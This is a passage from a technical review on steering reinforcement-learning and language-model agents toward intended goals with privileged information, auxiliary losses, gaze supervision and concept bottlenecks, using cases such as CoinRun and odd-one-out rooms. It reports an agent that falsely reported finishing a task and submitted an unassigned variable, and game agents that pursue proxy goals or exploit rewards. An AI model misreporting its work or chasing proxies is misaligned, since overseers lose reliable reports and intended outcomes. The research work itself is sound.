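Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, distinguish the potential of privileged information $x^\star$ from its realisation. The potential is how much a model would improve if it had $x^\star$ in both training and use. The realisation is how much of that improvement remains when the model has $x^\star$ only in training.

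*Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) tested whether clicks and additions to the basket, used as privileged information, could help predict whether online shoppers would buy something. A teacher with this information scored 73.2 on a scale where guessing scores zero, but a student distilled from it scored 62.9, slightly below the 63.1 of an ordinary network. Distillation also gave no meaningful benefit on datasets about heart disease, asteroids, and smoking and drinking.

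Provodin and colleagues then reran some of the experiments that had seemed to show a benefit. In a synthetic task from Lopez-Paz and colleagues, distillation raised accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 training examples, but with 2,000 examples the ordinary model also reached 95%. A gain in recognising handwritten digits disappeared when they trained every model for longer.

TRAM uses two heads that share an encoder. One head receives the privileged information $x^\star$ and trains the encoder. The other head then learns to predict without $x^\star$ while the encoder stays fixed. In a synthetic task, replacing $x^\star$ with zeros gave identical performance, so the benefit in that task came from the architecture.

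Some of this criticism doesn't apply to goal misgeneralization, because none of these experiments broke a correlation that had held throughout training. More data and longer training could replace privileged information in those experiments, but they can't separate the coin from the wall in fully confounded levels, so coin labels may still be useful.

The test with zeros does carry over. An extra head changes the encoder's gradients whatever it predicts, and this might change which goal the agent learns, as a new seed can. An experiment on representation supervision should therefore include a control head that predicts shuffled coin positions. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, call for the same kind of control when training language models with privileged information. They note that even a random training signal can raise scores in one model family, Qwen.

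Sharoni and Sabato study a method that learns a classifier together with a second function, which uses $x^\star$ to choose training examples to ignore. The VC dimension of a family of functions is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Earlier work had claimed that the dimensions of the classifier's family and the second function's family, $d$ and $d^\star$, add when the families are combined. Sharoni and Sabato construct two families of dimension 1 whose combination has dimension 3, and they prove that the combined dimension is at most about $13.77(d+d^\star+1)$.

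The method's worst-case guarantees can therefore beat those of ordinary training only if $d^\star$ is similar to $d$ or smaller. This favours simple privileged information, such as two coordinates, over richer information, such as a high-resolution copy of the image. The result concerns only this method, and richer information could still help in practice.

### Privileged teachers and critics in reinforcement learning

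A simulator stores the full state of its world, so robotics researchers often have privileged information without having to collect it. *Reinformed Dreamer* (2026) describes two early ways of using it: imitating a policy that has access to the full state, and giving the full state to the critic.

Imitation can go wrong because the teacher acts on facts the student can't observe. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and a student could find out which by first looking through a window. A teacher that already knows the answer never looks, so a student that copies it walks straight to a door and is wrong half the time. One remedy, cited in *Reinformed Dreamer*, is to constrain the teacher so that imitating it produces the best policy available to the student.

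A privileged critic avoids this problem because the policy never copies it. The critic only estimates how much better each action was than expected, and this estimate $A$ scales the policy's update:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,A(h_t,s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $h_t$ is the history available to the policy and $s_t$ is the true state. A critic that receives only $s_t$ gives biased updates because future reward also depends on what the agent remembers. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) presents an unbiased alternative, which later work describes as giving the critic both the history and the state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that any signal that depends on the state can replace the full state without introducing bias. *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric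 Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) replaces the full history with the policy's own memory, and the critic's loss doesn't need to be backpropagated into that memory.

Lack of bias is a drawback if we want to change the goal. If $Q$ is the expected future reward after an action, then averaging over the states that the agent can't distinguish gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}\big[Q(h,s,a)\big]=Q(h,a).$$

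The average update is therefore the same as with an accurate critic that has no privileged information. Even if the privileged critic received the coin's exact coordinates, the average update wouldn't favour the coin over the wall, because the two predict the same reward in every training level.

A privileged critic can still greatly improve an agent's skill. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) attributes the benefit to removing errors that arise when different states look the same to the agent. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), a policy with no memory had to cope with thruster faults it couldn't sense. Giving only the critic the true state of the faults raised the policy's success rate from 4.8% to 66.4%.

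### Privileged context for language-model agents

With a language model, the designer can put the privileged information in the prompt. In on-policy self-distillation, the same model acts as teacher and student. The student attempts a task $x$ and produces tokens $y$. The teacher, whose prompt also contains $x^\star$, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in that attempt. Training then reduces the gap between the two:

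$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_k D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,x^\star,y_{<k})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)\Big].$$

Implementations usually treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed, as *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) does with a stop-gradient. The gradient passes through the whole student network, so training changes both the student's representation and its readout.

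*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) used the actions of a stronger model as privileged information. Its main method, π-Distill, can train the teacher to succeed while staying close to the student, train the student on the teacher's attempts, or do both. With Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning alone solved 27.5% of held-out travel-planning tasks and 23.9% of retail customer-service tasks. The versions of π-Distill solved 40.7% to 44.1% of the travel tasks and 29.7% to 31.1% of the retail tasks. Self-distillation combined with reward solved 37.5% of the travel tasks and 27.3% of the retail tasks.

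Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from self-distillation in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*. Their agents wrote code to operate simulated apps in the AppWorld benchmark. The table shows the average of eight measures of task completion.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Reward only | 10.6 | 25.6 | 27.2 |
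| Self-distillation only | 3.4 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Reward and self-distillation | 6.0 | 12.3 | 14.7 |
| Self-practice | 16.7 | 27.4 | 32.5 |

In one example, the teacher's prompt named the right data source, and the teacher solved the task in two quick steps. The trained student learned to imitate the teacher's confident manner but lacked the information that justified it. It also took two quick steps, but it queried the wrong source, reported that it was finished before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned.

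Their alternative, self-practice, uses the privileged information only to generate better attempts. When most attempts at a task fail, another model writes a short instruction, and the agent tries again with the instruction in its prompt. Training then reinforces the successful attempts using ordinary reward, with the instruction still in the prompt. This works because the instruction usually determines only a few steps, so reinforcing the other steps also helps the agent when it has no instruction.

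Penaloza and colleagues' version of self-distillation measures the gap between student and teacher in the opposite direction, so the student is under less pressure to reproduce everything the teacher might do. That may explain part of the disagreement, but the two groups also used different tasks and privileged information. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) avoids the problem by training a separate small model to write advice, so the privileged information never enters the acting agent's training.

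These experiments and the ones with critics measured task success, which is a matter of skill. The experiments with classifiers measured accuracy. Xie and colleagues and Han and colleagues also changed the test distribution, so their results give some evidence about which features a classifier depends on. None of this work put an intended goal in conflict with a proxy and measured which one an agent pursued.

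### Choosing a target

Choosing privileged information by how much it improves training performance would reject the coin's position. Bokov and colleagues estimate potential from training error, and one of Ebi and colleagues' tests checks whether a signal improves predictions of future reward. In confounded levels, an agent that can see the wall already earns full reward and can predict it. The coin's position therefore adds nothing by either measure, even though the agent needs it once the coin moves. The designer has to choose the target by other criteria.

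The target should track the intended goal even where the proxy fails. The direction from the agent to the coin does, while the distance to the end of the level doesn't. In the keys and chests game, the number of unopened chests would be a better target than the number of keys in view. In Cropland, location was accurate, easy to obtain and informative in training, but it was still the wrong target.

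It should also vary separately from the proxy in the data used for the auxiliary loss. Otherwise a head, like a probe, can predict the coin's coordinates by finding the wall. The designer can check this before training. In the two-feature example, suppose the target is $c$, both values are equally common, and $c$ and $p$ agree in a fraction $q$ of the examples. Their correlation is $2q-1$, so the share of the target's variance that the proxy leaves unexplained is

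$$1-(2q-1)^2=4q(1-q).$$

Qiu and colleagues found that the gradient for the intended feature shrinks by this factor, which reaches zero when the two always agree. An auxiliary loss on fully confounded frames therefore has much the same weakness as the reward. Frames with moved coins fix this even without rewards.

Finally, the agent must be able to infer the target from what it observes. *Beyond Post-Hoc Rewards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into training. Its model, which represents text and images for search, writes some of its reasoning with access to privileged examples. Training transfers a piece of that reasoning to the ordinary model, which lacks those examples, only to the extent that the piece is useful and the ordinary model could plausibly have produced it from the input alone. The method raised the average score over 78 tasks by 3.2 points for a smaller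 model and 3.3 for a larger one.

When the coin in CoinRun is off the screen and the agent can't infer its position, the best guess is where coins usually are, which in the original levels is the right-hand end. An auxiliary loss on those frames would train the encoder to represent this proxy. The designer should therefore apply the loss only when the coin is visible or, if the agent saw the coin earlier, give it a memory.

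## Training the agent to predict the intended feature

Testing whether a label can change an agent's goal requires a reward that fits several goals, a label for one of them, and a test where those goals conflict. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) has all three, and it provides the most direct evidence that predicting a feature can make an agent pursue it.

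### Finding the odd one out

The agents moved around a 9-by-9 room with four objects in it and earned a reward of 1 for walking onto the right one. The objects came in 19 colours, 11 shapes and 6 textures. In the confounded training rooms, three objects had the same colour, shape and texture, and the target differed from them in all three. A room might hold three green striped triangles and one red chequered square. An agent could earn full reward by looking for the odd colour, the odd shape, the odd texture or some mixture of these.

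The test rooms separated the three goals. One object had an odd colour, another an odd shape and another an odd texture, and the last had no odd feature. The agent had to walk to its choice, so the test measures which goal it pursues, though only over short distances.

Each agent had an encoder for the image, a memory that combined what it had seen over time, and several output heads that read from the memory. One head chose actions. In some agents, an explanation head generated a sentence about the objects, one word at a time, and the game supplied the correct sentence during training. The loss on each word updated the explanation head, the memory and the encoder. The agents never received these sentences as input, and the explanation head had no direct connection to the action head, so it could affect behaviour only by changing the representation that both heads used.

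Lampinen and colleagues trained one group of agents without explanations and three groups with explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. The table shows the percentage of test rooms in which each group chose the object with the odd colour, the odd shape or the odd texture.

| Feature | Chosen without explanations | Chosen when the explanations mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
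| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Agents trained without explanations favoured colour, which networks tend to learn most easily. Those trained with explanations mostly pursued whichever feature they had learned to mention, even though the reward was the same in every group.

Each condition had only three seeds, but the explanations changed the agents' choices by 40 to 71 percentage points, and the standard deviation across seeds never exceeded 7.6 points. The three kinds of explanation also act as controls for one another, because they used the same head and the same loss but produced three different preferences. If an extra head had merely disturbed training, it would not have pushed each group towards the feature in its own labels.

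### Why the labels could break the tie

A head can predict its target from the proxy on fully confounded frames. The explanation head did not have this problem because the rooms were only partly confounded. The object with the odd colour always had the odd shape too, but particular colours and shapes were paired differently from one episode to the next. Red objects were sometimes squares and sometimes triangles, so a head couldn't predict an object's shape from its colour. If the game draws shapes evenly and independently of colour, a head with access only to colour would predict the shape correctly about one time in 11.

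The original CoinRun levels don't have this kind of variation, so the odd-one-out result is not evidence that coin labels on those levels would work.

Some real training data may resemble the odd-one-out rooms more closely. Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations in which someone requests a cup by colour, and the requested cup is always the nearest one. Both "take the requested cup" and "take the nearest cup" fit these demonstrations. But the colours of the cups vary between demonstrations, so the designer could use the existing recordings to train a head that predicts the colours, and the head would have to learn about colour rather than distance.

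### Labels for a feature and labels for the goal

According to the appendix of Lampinen and colleagues' paper, the agents in the confounded experiment learned to predict two kinds of sentence. One described an object when the agent stood next to it. The other explained the result after the agent had made its choice, in the form "Correct because it is uniquely" followed by a feature. Anyone who understands English could learn the goal from the second kind, which is a reason to doubt the paper's claim that no direct cue linked the reward to the explained feature.

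However, the agents started with no knowledge of language, and in the confounded rooms they could predict the second sentence without working out which feature was unique. The memory received the latest reward as an input, so the head could use the reward to choose between the "correct" and "incorrect" wording. It then only had to name the shape of the object the agent had just chosen. This also works after mistakes, because an incorrect object has the same shape as the other non-targets. For these agents, the sentence may be little more than a shape label that arrives with the reward.

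The paper's other experiments give mixed evidence on whether descriptions alone would have been enough. In the ordinary version of the task, the target was unique in only one feature, and the other features came in matching pairs. Agents in the two-dimensional room learned this task with either kind of sentence alone, but learned faster with both.

The results were different on a harder task, where each episode had four trials and a single feature determined the reward throughout. In the first three trials, the agent could use a "magic wand" to change one object's colour, shape or texture, then choose an object that the change had made odd and see whether it earned a reward. In the last trial, which was worth ten times as much, different objects had the odd colour, shape and texture. Agents that learned to predict both kinds of sentence chose correctly in 90.5% of the hard episodes, compared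 with 24.6% for agents without explanations. Predicting only the descriptions of objects produced no learning on the hard levels, while predicting only the sentences about reward, which named the rewarded feature in this task, produced some.

The confounded experiment therefore lacks a condition in which agents learn to predict only the descriptions. That condition is important because training an agent to predict a coin's coordinates is similar to training it to predict a description. Lampinen and colleagues' result is strong evidence that labels can determine the goal when some of them arrive with the reward and name the intended feature, but weaker evidence that purely perceptual labels can.

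A later paper, *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), repeats the confounded experiment with passive learners, which train on recorded behaviour instead of acting. They also generalized according to the explanations, so those that had learned to predict explanations about shape tended to choose the odd shape. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the agent exploring and collecting its own rewards. The paper connects this with language models, whose training text contains many explanations. But a language model already partly understands what "correct because" means, so it might infer the goal much more directly from the same explanation.

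### Whether any extra prediction would do

Many auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning, such as reconstructing the input image or predicting the next observation, aren't specific to any goal. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when rewards are rare, an agent's representation tends to capture only what predicts reward, and extra targets can broaden it. Auxiliary tasks help most when the target matters for the main task and the agent has to remember or infer it because it can't read it directly off the current observation.

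In the two-dimensional version of the ordinary task, Lampinen and colleagues trained every agent with an image reconstruction loss. Reconstructing an image requires information about every object's shape and texture, so even the agents without explanations had a training signal about these features. Agents also trained with explanations solved 91.3% of episodes, compared with 61.9% for those without. Removing the reconstruction loss barely changed this pattern.

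Agents without explanations still mostly learned to use the easy features. They solved the episodes where position was the relevant feature and some of those where colour was, but made little progress with shape or texture. When Lampinen and colleagues used only position and colour as relevant features, agents without explanations learned as quickly as the others.

The paper's settings for two-dimensional tasks include the reconstruction loss, so the agents in the confounded experiment were probably trained with it, yet they still favoured colour. In CoinRun, reconstruction could even strengthen the proxy, the end wall. The loss averages the error over all pixels, so an encoder reduces it most by representing large things accurately, and the wall is much larger than the coin.

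Several other controls used the ordinary task or the wand task:

- **Explanations as input.** Agents that received the sentences as input did no better than agents without them. If an agent also had to predict the sentences, receiving them removed some of the benefit, presumably because it could copy them without learning anything about the objects.
- **Irrelevant explanations.** Sentences drawn at random from all possible ones had no benefit. This is the language equivalent of training a head on shuffled coin positions.
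- **Practice with the features.** In half the episodes, some agents received an instruction such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. This taught them to recognise the features but hardly helped them find the odd one out.

The last control is the most surprising because the agents had a reason to represent each feature and use it to choose an object, yet what they learned didn't carry over to the odd-one-out episodes, even in a version with a separate action head for each task. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that predicting explanations works better because it engages the features when they matter for the main task. Since the experiment had only two seeds per condition and no confounding, we can't tell whether this training would have changed which goal the agents preferred.

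### When reward already teaches the feature

A loss that trains the agent to predict a feature can also be redundant. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured this in tasks where the correct internal state is known at every step. In one family of tasks, an agent helps write a binary number. At each step, the agent gets to choose the next digit with probability one half, and otherwise the environment picks it at random. At the end, the agent earns a reward of 1 if the number is divisible by $k$ and 0 otherwise.

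To play well, the agent has to keep track of the number's remainder when divided by $k$. If the remainder is $q$ and the next digit is $a$, the new remainder is

$$q'=(2q+a)\bmod k.$$

With $k=5$, for example, appending the digit 1 to a number with remainder 3 gives a new remainder of 2. The agent observes every digit but never the remainder. Allchin confirmed that the small recurrent network could represent the remainder perfectly if trained directly on it, so any shortfall when it was trained on reward was a failure of learning, not capacity.

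Some agents learned from reward alone, using the algorithm PPO, while others also had a head trained to predict the true remainder. The table gives reward as a fraction of the best achievable. The probe gap is how much more accurate a linear probe is than always guessing the most common remainder. The last column gives the probe gap for agents trained on reward alone, divided by the gap for agents with the prediction head.

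| $k$ | Reward without the extra loss | Change with the extra loss | Share of the probe gap from reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 99% |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 52% |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 61% |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 55% |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 31% |

The extra loss hardly changed performance when $k$ was 2 or 3, because the agent had already learned most of the same things from reward. For larger values of $k$, the loss helped a lot. With five seeds per task and wide variation between them, the order of the middle rows doesn't mean much, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is clear.

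Allchin also tested whether agents used what the loss had taught them. In seven agents trained with this loss, editing the activations to indicate a different remainder changed the preferred digit to the predicted one in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. So the extra loss affected what the agents' actions depended on as well as what a probe could decode.

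The paper proposes a reason why reward teaches some states so poorly. In the simplest example, the agent earns a reward if a string of digits contains an even number of 1s. Suppose the agent chooses a digit and the environment later picks one at random. If the agent's later choices don't respond to what has happened, even and odd totals are equally likely, whatever the agent chose. The earlier choice affects the expected reward only if the agent controls every remaining step. If it controls each step with probability $c$, and $s$ steps remain, it controls all of them with probability $c^s$. With $c=\tfrac12$ and ten steps left, that probability is less than one in a thousand.

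More generally, suppose that no digit ever sends two different states to the same next state. The average learning signal for an early choice is then at most

$$B\sqrt{|Q|}\,\big(c+(1-c)\sigma\big)^s,$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of states, $B$ limits the size of the policy's gradient at one step, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which one random digit shrinks differences between states. For $k=5$, $\sigma$ is about 0.81, so the last factor falls to about 0.37 after ten steps and 0.04 after 31. A loss on the true state avoids this decay because it supplies an error at every step, whatever happens later. Allchin presents the bound only as a candidate explanation, since a trained agent can respond to later digits and escape it.

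Of 153 randomly generated tasks, 103 had no symbol that merges states. The agent did not learn the state adequately from reward in 86 of those 103 tasks, compared with 20 of the other 50. A designer who knows a task's rules could check before training whether any symbol merges states, to judge whether a state loss is likely to be worthwhile.

Allchin's agents failed to learn the state in 106 tasks. They performed badly in most of these, and came within 15% of the best possible reward in only two. Agents trained on reward alone also did badly at divisibility by 11, where adding the state loss helped a lot. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, already earns nearly full reward in training, but that reward doesn't favour the coin over the wall. The finding that a state loss adds little when performance is already good therefore shouldn't discourage anyone from labelling the coin.

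The reward can also carry information about the state. Allchin gave agents a small bonus at each step for moving to a state with better prospects under the best possible play. The bonus produced nearly the same probe gap as the state loss on the even-number task (0.30 compared with 0.28) and for $k=3$ (0.35 compared with 0.36). But bonuses of this form leave the best policies unchanged, so they can speed up learning without separating two goals that earn equal reward.

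### Predicting an observation instead of the state

Designers often don't have labels for the true state, so Allchin tried a loss that doesn't need them. At every step, the agent received an extra symbol that identified the current state with probability $\beta$ and was otherwise random. A head had to predict this symbol before the agent observed it. The symbol was part of the agent's ordinary experience, so it wasn't privileged information.

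For $k=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, agents with this loss earned 0.93 of the best possible reward and had a probe gap of 0.47. But most of the improvement came from the symbols, since agents that received them without having to predict them earned 0.90 and had a probe gap of 0.38. When the symbols were pure noise, predicting them didn't help, and agents earned 0.50.

The prediction loss mattered more in longer episodes. Training episodes had 4 to 32 steps. In test episodes of 65 to 128 steps, the loss raised reward from 0.61 to 0.80, though results with the loss varied considerably between the five seeds (standard deviation 0.14). This out-of-distribution gain was only in skill, because the agents had the same goal in short and long episodes and no proxy would have led to different actions in the long ones.

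### The agent that followed its partner

The labels in the odd-one-out experiment described features of the intended goal, but a designer might also supervise a feature that supports a proxy. This may have happened with the agent that followed its partner through the wrong sequence of spheres. Shah and colleagues note that the agent's training included an auxiliary loss for predicting the partner's relative position, although the agent was never rewarded for following.

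Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) built this agent in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. It earned +1 for each sphere it visited in the right order and −1 for a mistake. It had to discover the order in each episode. With five spheres, a random order is correct only one time in 12, so an agent that explored alone mostly received penalties. An expert partner that knew the order was present for part of the episode.

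The agent sensed its surroundings with simulated laser beams. At each step, an extra head used the agent's memory and current action to predict the partner's position relative to the agent. A privileged sensor supplied the true position for the loss but was never an input to the network. When the partner was absent, the loss was zero.

Bhoopchand and colleagues trained the agent with and without this loss, using ten seeds. Without it, the agent scored zero and ignored its partner. With it, the agent learned to follow the partner and later to remember the route after the partner disappeared. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier preprint of the work, reports that agents paid more attention to the partner when the loss had a higher weight, and that a linear probe detected the partner's presence much better in agents trained with the loss.

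The resulting agent followed its partner very closely. Every correct order of spheres also works in reverse, but over 1,000 trials the agent always completed its cycles in the direction the partner had demonstrated. The preprint reports that when the partner demonstrated a wrong order, the agent repeated it even after the partner had gone. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent could observe the penalties it received for following a bad partner.

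The ablation shows only that the agent needed the loss to learn to follow its partner. Without the loss, the agent followed neither its partner nor the correct order, so the ablation doesn't show that the loss gave the agent the wrong goal or that the agent would otherwise have learned the intended one. Neither paper reports testing the ablated agent with a bad partner, though an agent that ignores its partner would probably not follow a bad one.

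The preprint instead attributes the failure to training with partners that were nearly always right, so whenever a partner was present, following it and visiting the spheres in the right order led to the same actions. The preprint proposes training with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones with different goals, so that the agent learns when to rely on them.

Another of their experiments suggests that an agent trained with this loss doesn't have to keep following its partner. In a small, empty world with four spheres, an agent with the same loss first learned to follow its partner, then to remember the route, and finally to do without the partner. By the end, it tried visiting the spheres in different orders itself and used the correct order more efficiently than the expert did. The researchers wanted to study imitation, so they deliberately kept the main agent from reaching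 this last stage by making its worlds harder as it improved. The difficulty of the training tasks therefore also affected how much the agent relied on its partner.

A direct test would use a world easy enough for agents to learn the task both with and without the loss. The experimenter could then give both groups a bad partner and compare how long they followed it. If the group with the loss followed it longer, the supervised feature would have strengthened the proxy.

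Even without that test, this agent shows the risk of choosing labels by their effect on training performance. The auxiliary loss raised the agent's score from zero to a high level, and few others could do better by that measure. The partner's position was accurate, relevant and useful for learning, but it indicated the intended goal only while the partner was competent.

### Choosing the weight and the timing

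The weight $\lambda$ on the extra loss was 0.033 in the confounded experiment and 10 for the partner-following agent. These weights aren't comparable because one loss sums the errors on all the words in a sentence, while the other measures a distance in rescaled coordinates. Lampinen and colleagues chose their weight so that the explanation loss and the reinforcement learning losses would be roughly equal early in training. This is a reasonable starting point, but equal losses can still have very different gradients at the encoder.

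The designer can't use reward from confounded training to find the best value of $\lambda$, so they have to compare values on some deconfounded levels. They should test a wide range, because the effect of $\lambda$ may not be gradual. In the two-feature example, strengthening the intended feature didn't change the agent's choices until that feature became stronger than the proxy. A designer who tried only small values of $\lambda$ might wrongly conclude that the supervision didn't work.

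Adding the loss at the start of training is probably safer than adding it later. In the ordinary odd-one-out task, the explanation loss fell sharply well before the agents mastered the task, so the features were available while the agents were still learning to earn reward. Brown and Young found that early preferences can persist, so a loss added later might have less effect, but none of the experiments here added the loss to an agent that already pursued a proxy.

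The timing within an episode matters too. Lampinen and colleagues showed their agents sentences that were relevant to the objects in the room but appeared at random moments. The agents learned the ordinary task much more slowly than with well-timed sentences, and they didn't learn the wand task at all. In the preprint on the partner-following agent, predicting the partner's present position worked better than predicting its past or future positions. This suggests that a CoinRun agent should predict where the coin is now, in frames where it can see the coin and has to decide which way to go.

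## Forcing decisions through chosen features

An auxiliary loss adds information to the representation without taking any away, so an agent trained to predict the coin's position can still rely on the wall. A designer can also try to restrict what the policy depends on. Recordings of human gaze can shape where in the image the encoder is active, a concept bottleneck can limit what the readout receives, and gradient routing can control which part of the network learns from which episodes.

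### The brake light on the dashboard

In imitation learning, an agent learns to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. Suppose a driving agent trains on video from inside a car with a brake indicator on the dashboard. The indicator is on in every frame where the driver is braking, so the agent can predict braking from the indicator and never learn about traffic lights. When the agent drives, the indicator stays off until the agent brakes, so it has no cue to start braking. Researchers call it causal confusion when an agent relies on something that predicts the expert's action but doesn't cause it.

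*GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) adapts this example from de Haan and colleagues and proposes a remedy based on eye tracking. A driver deciding whether to brake looks at the traffic light rather than the dashboard, and an eye tracker can record this without extra effort from the driver. The agent needs the recordings only in training. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) points out that much earlier work with gaze also used it as privileged information, though without calling it that.

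GABRIL turns each recording into a mask $g_i$ that is bright where the expert looked, with fainter and wider spots for gaze in nearby past and future frames. Write $E$ for the encoder, $D$ for the readout and $G$ for a function that turns the encoder's activations into a predicted mask. The loss over $N$ frames, with $M$ pixels in each mask, is

$$L=L_{\text{imitation}}+\frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert G(E(x_i))-g_i\big\rVert^2 .$$

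$G$ has no trainable parameters. It averages the magnitudes of the last convolutional layer's activations over the channels, applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The loss can therefore fall only if the encoder itself becomes more active where the expert looked and less active elsewhere. An ordinary auxiliary head could instead reduce the loss by learning to extract the gaze from wherever the encoder stored it.

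Banayeeanzade and colleagues motivate this with a short proof. Suppose that the confounders, such as the brake indicator, don't affect the expert's gaze, that the encoder reproduces the gaze exactly, and that $G$ is invertible. Then

$$\pi(x)=D(E(x))=D\big(G^{-1}(g)\big),$$

so the action depends only on the gaze, and changing the indicator can't change it.

The invertibility assumption fails in practice, and it has to fail for the policy to be useful. A driver may look at the same spot whether the light is red or green, so gaze locations alone don't determine when to brake. The encoder has to keep more information than the gaze contains, and because $G$ averages over channels, many activation patterns produce the same mask. An encoder could match the mask perfectly and still carry information about the indicator in the pattern across channels at the traffic light's location, if those units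 receive input from enough of the image. The loss discourages reliance on the indicator but doesn't rule it out. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also note that confounders can distract even an expert.

### Gaze in games and robots

They recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained agents on two versions of each game, the normal one and one that displayed the previous action in the picture. In the second version, an agent could imitate well by repeating the displayed action. They trained eight agents per method and game. The table gives the average gain in score over plain imitation.

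| Method | What it does | Normal games | Previous action shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | Shapes the encoder's activations with gaze | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GRIL | Predicts gaze as an extra output | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD | Uses gaze to decide which activations to drop at random | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | Hides whole objects at random, without gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL with GMD | Combines the two | 22.7% | 32.7% |

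GRIL, the method closest to the auxiliary heads of the previous section, gained less than half as much as GABRIL in both versions. This suggests that shaping the activations directly works better than training the agent to output gaze. No method was best in every game. In RoadRunner with the previous action shown, GABRIL scored 9,166, about the same as plain imitation (9,177), while GMD scored 15,600.

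The abstract's figure of 179% compares GABRIL's gain over plain imitation with the gains of other methods, and is not the size of that gain. The averages above give smaller margins. GABRIL's gain is 51% larger than GMD's when the previous action is shown, and OREO ties with GABRIL in the normal games.

The percentages also don't show how much the indicator still lowered scores. In Q\*bert, displaying the previous action cut plain imitation's score from 8,646 to 3,597, and GABRIL raised it only to 5,840. In 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the indicator on the screen scored lower than plain imitation without it. Gaze reduced the agents' reliance on the indicator but did not eliminate it. The method also isn't designed for agents that work out the previous action from a sequence of frames and repeat it, since a gaze mask marks places in an image rather than moments.

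In simulated driving, on tasks chosen because they could cause confusion, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to real robots by training a policy's visual attention to match the operator's gaze. Average success over 18 tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Real gaze worked better than generic attention targets, so the gain didn't come merely from adding a loss. But these tasks didn't require the policy to choose between an intended object and a proxy.

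*ActGaze* (2026) alters parts of the image and observes how a trained policy's actions change, instead of recording gaze. It warns that a policy can have low action error while relying on the wrong cues. That warning also applies to the method's own targets. If a policy brakes because of the dashboard indicator, altering the indicator will change the policy's actions, and the method may mark the indicator as important.

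### Pong through a bottleneck

A concept bottleneck gives the readout fewer features to use. One model turns the input into a short list of named quantities, $c=g(x)$, and another computes the action from that list alone, $a=f(c)$.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes such agents, called SCoBots, built for Atari games. They receive a list of objects with properties such as position, then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns from reward to choose actions from these values, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree that a person can read.

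The tree for Pong unexpectedly showed that the agent chose its moves from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignored the ball. The game makes the enemy's paddle follow the ball, and the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6% over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable cue. For ordinary agents trained on pixels, maps of the important parts of the image had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so those agents had seemed to play sensibly.

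Delfosse and colleagues then made the enemy's paddle invisible while it kept playing. Both the pixel agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play. The bottleneck had revealed the shortcut but not prevented it, because the list of objects included the enemy's paddle.

They next removed the enemy from the list and trained new agents. These scored 17.5 on average in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that had the full list, so the remaining features were enough to play well. The new agents could also play against the invisible enemy, but this is guaranteed when object detection is accurate, because the agent's input is the same whether the enemy is visible or not.

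The paper calls the original problem goal misalignment, but a drop to random play is a loss of skill. Another of the paper's altered games, in which the enemy's paddle stops moving after it returns the ball, could provide better evidence about the goal. An agent that carefully lined up with the motionless paddle while the ball went past would be competently pursuing the wrong goal.

Removing concepts also can't correct a bad reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to rescue a captive joey, but punching monkeys earns more points, so the agents punched monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues fixed this with an extra reward for moving towards the joey.

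### How a bottleneck leaks

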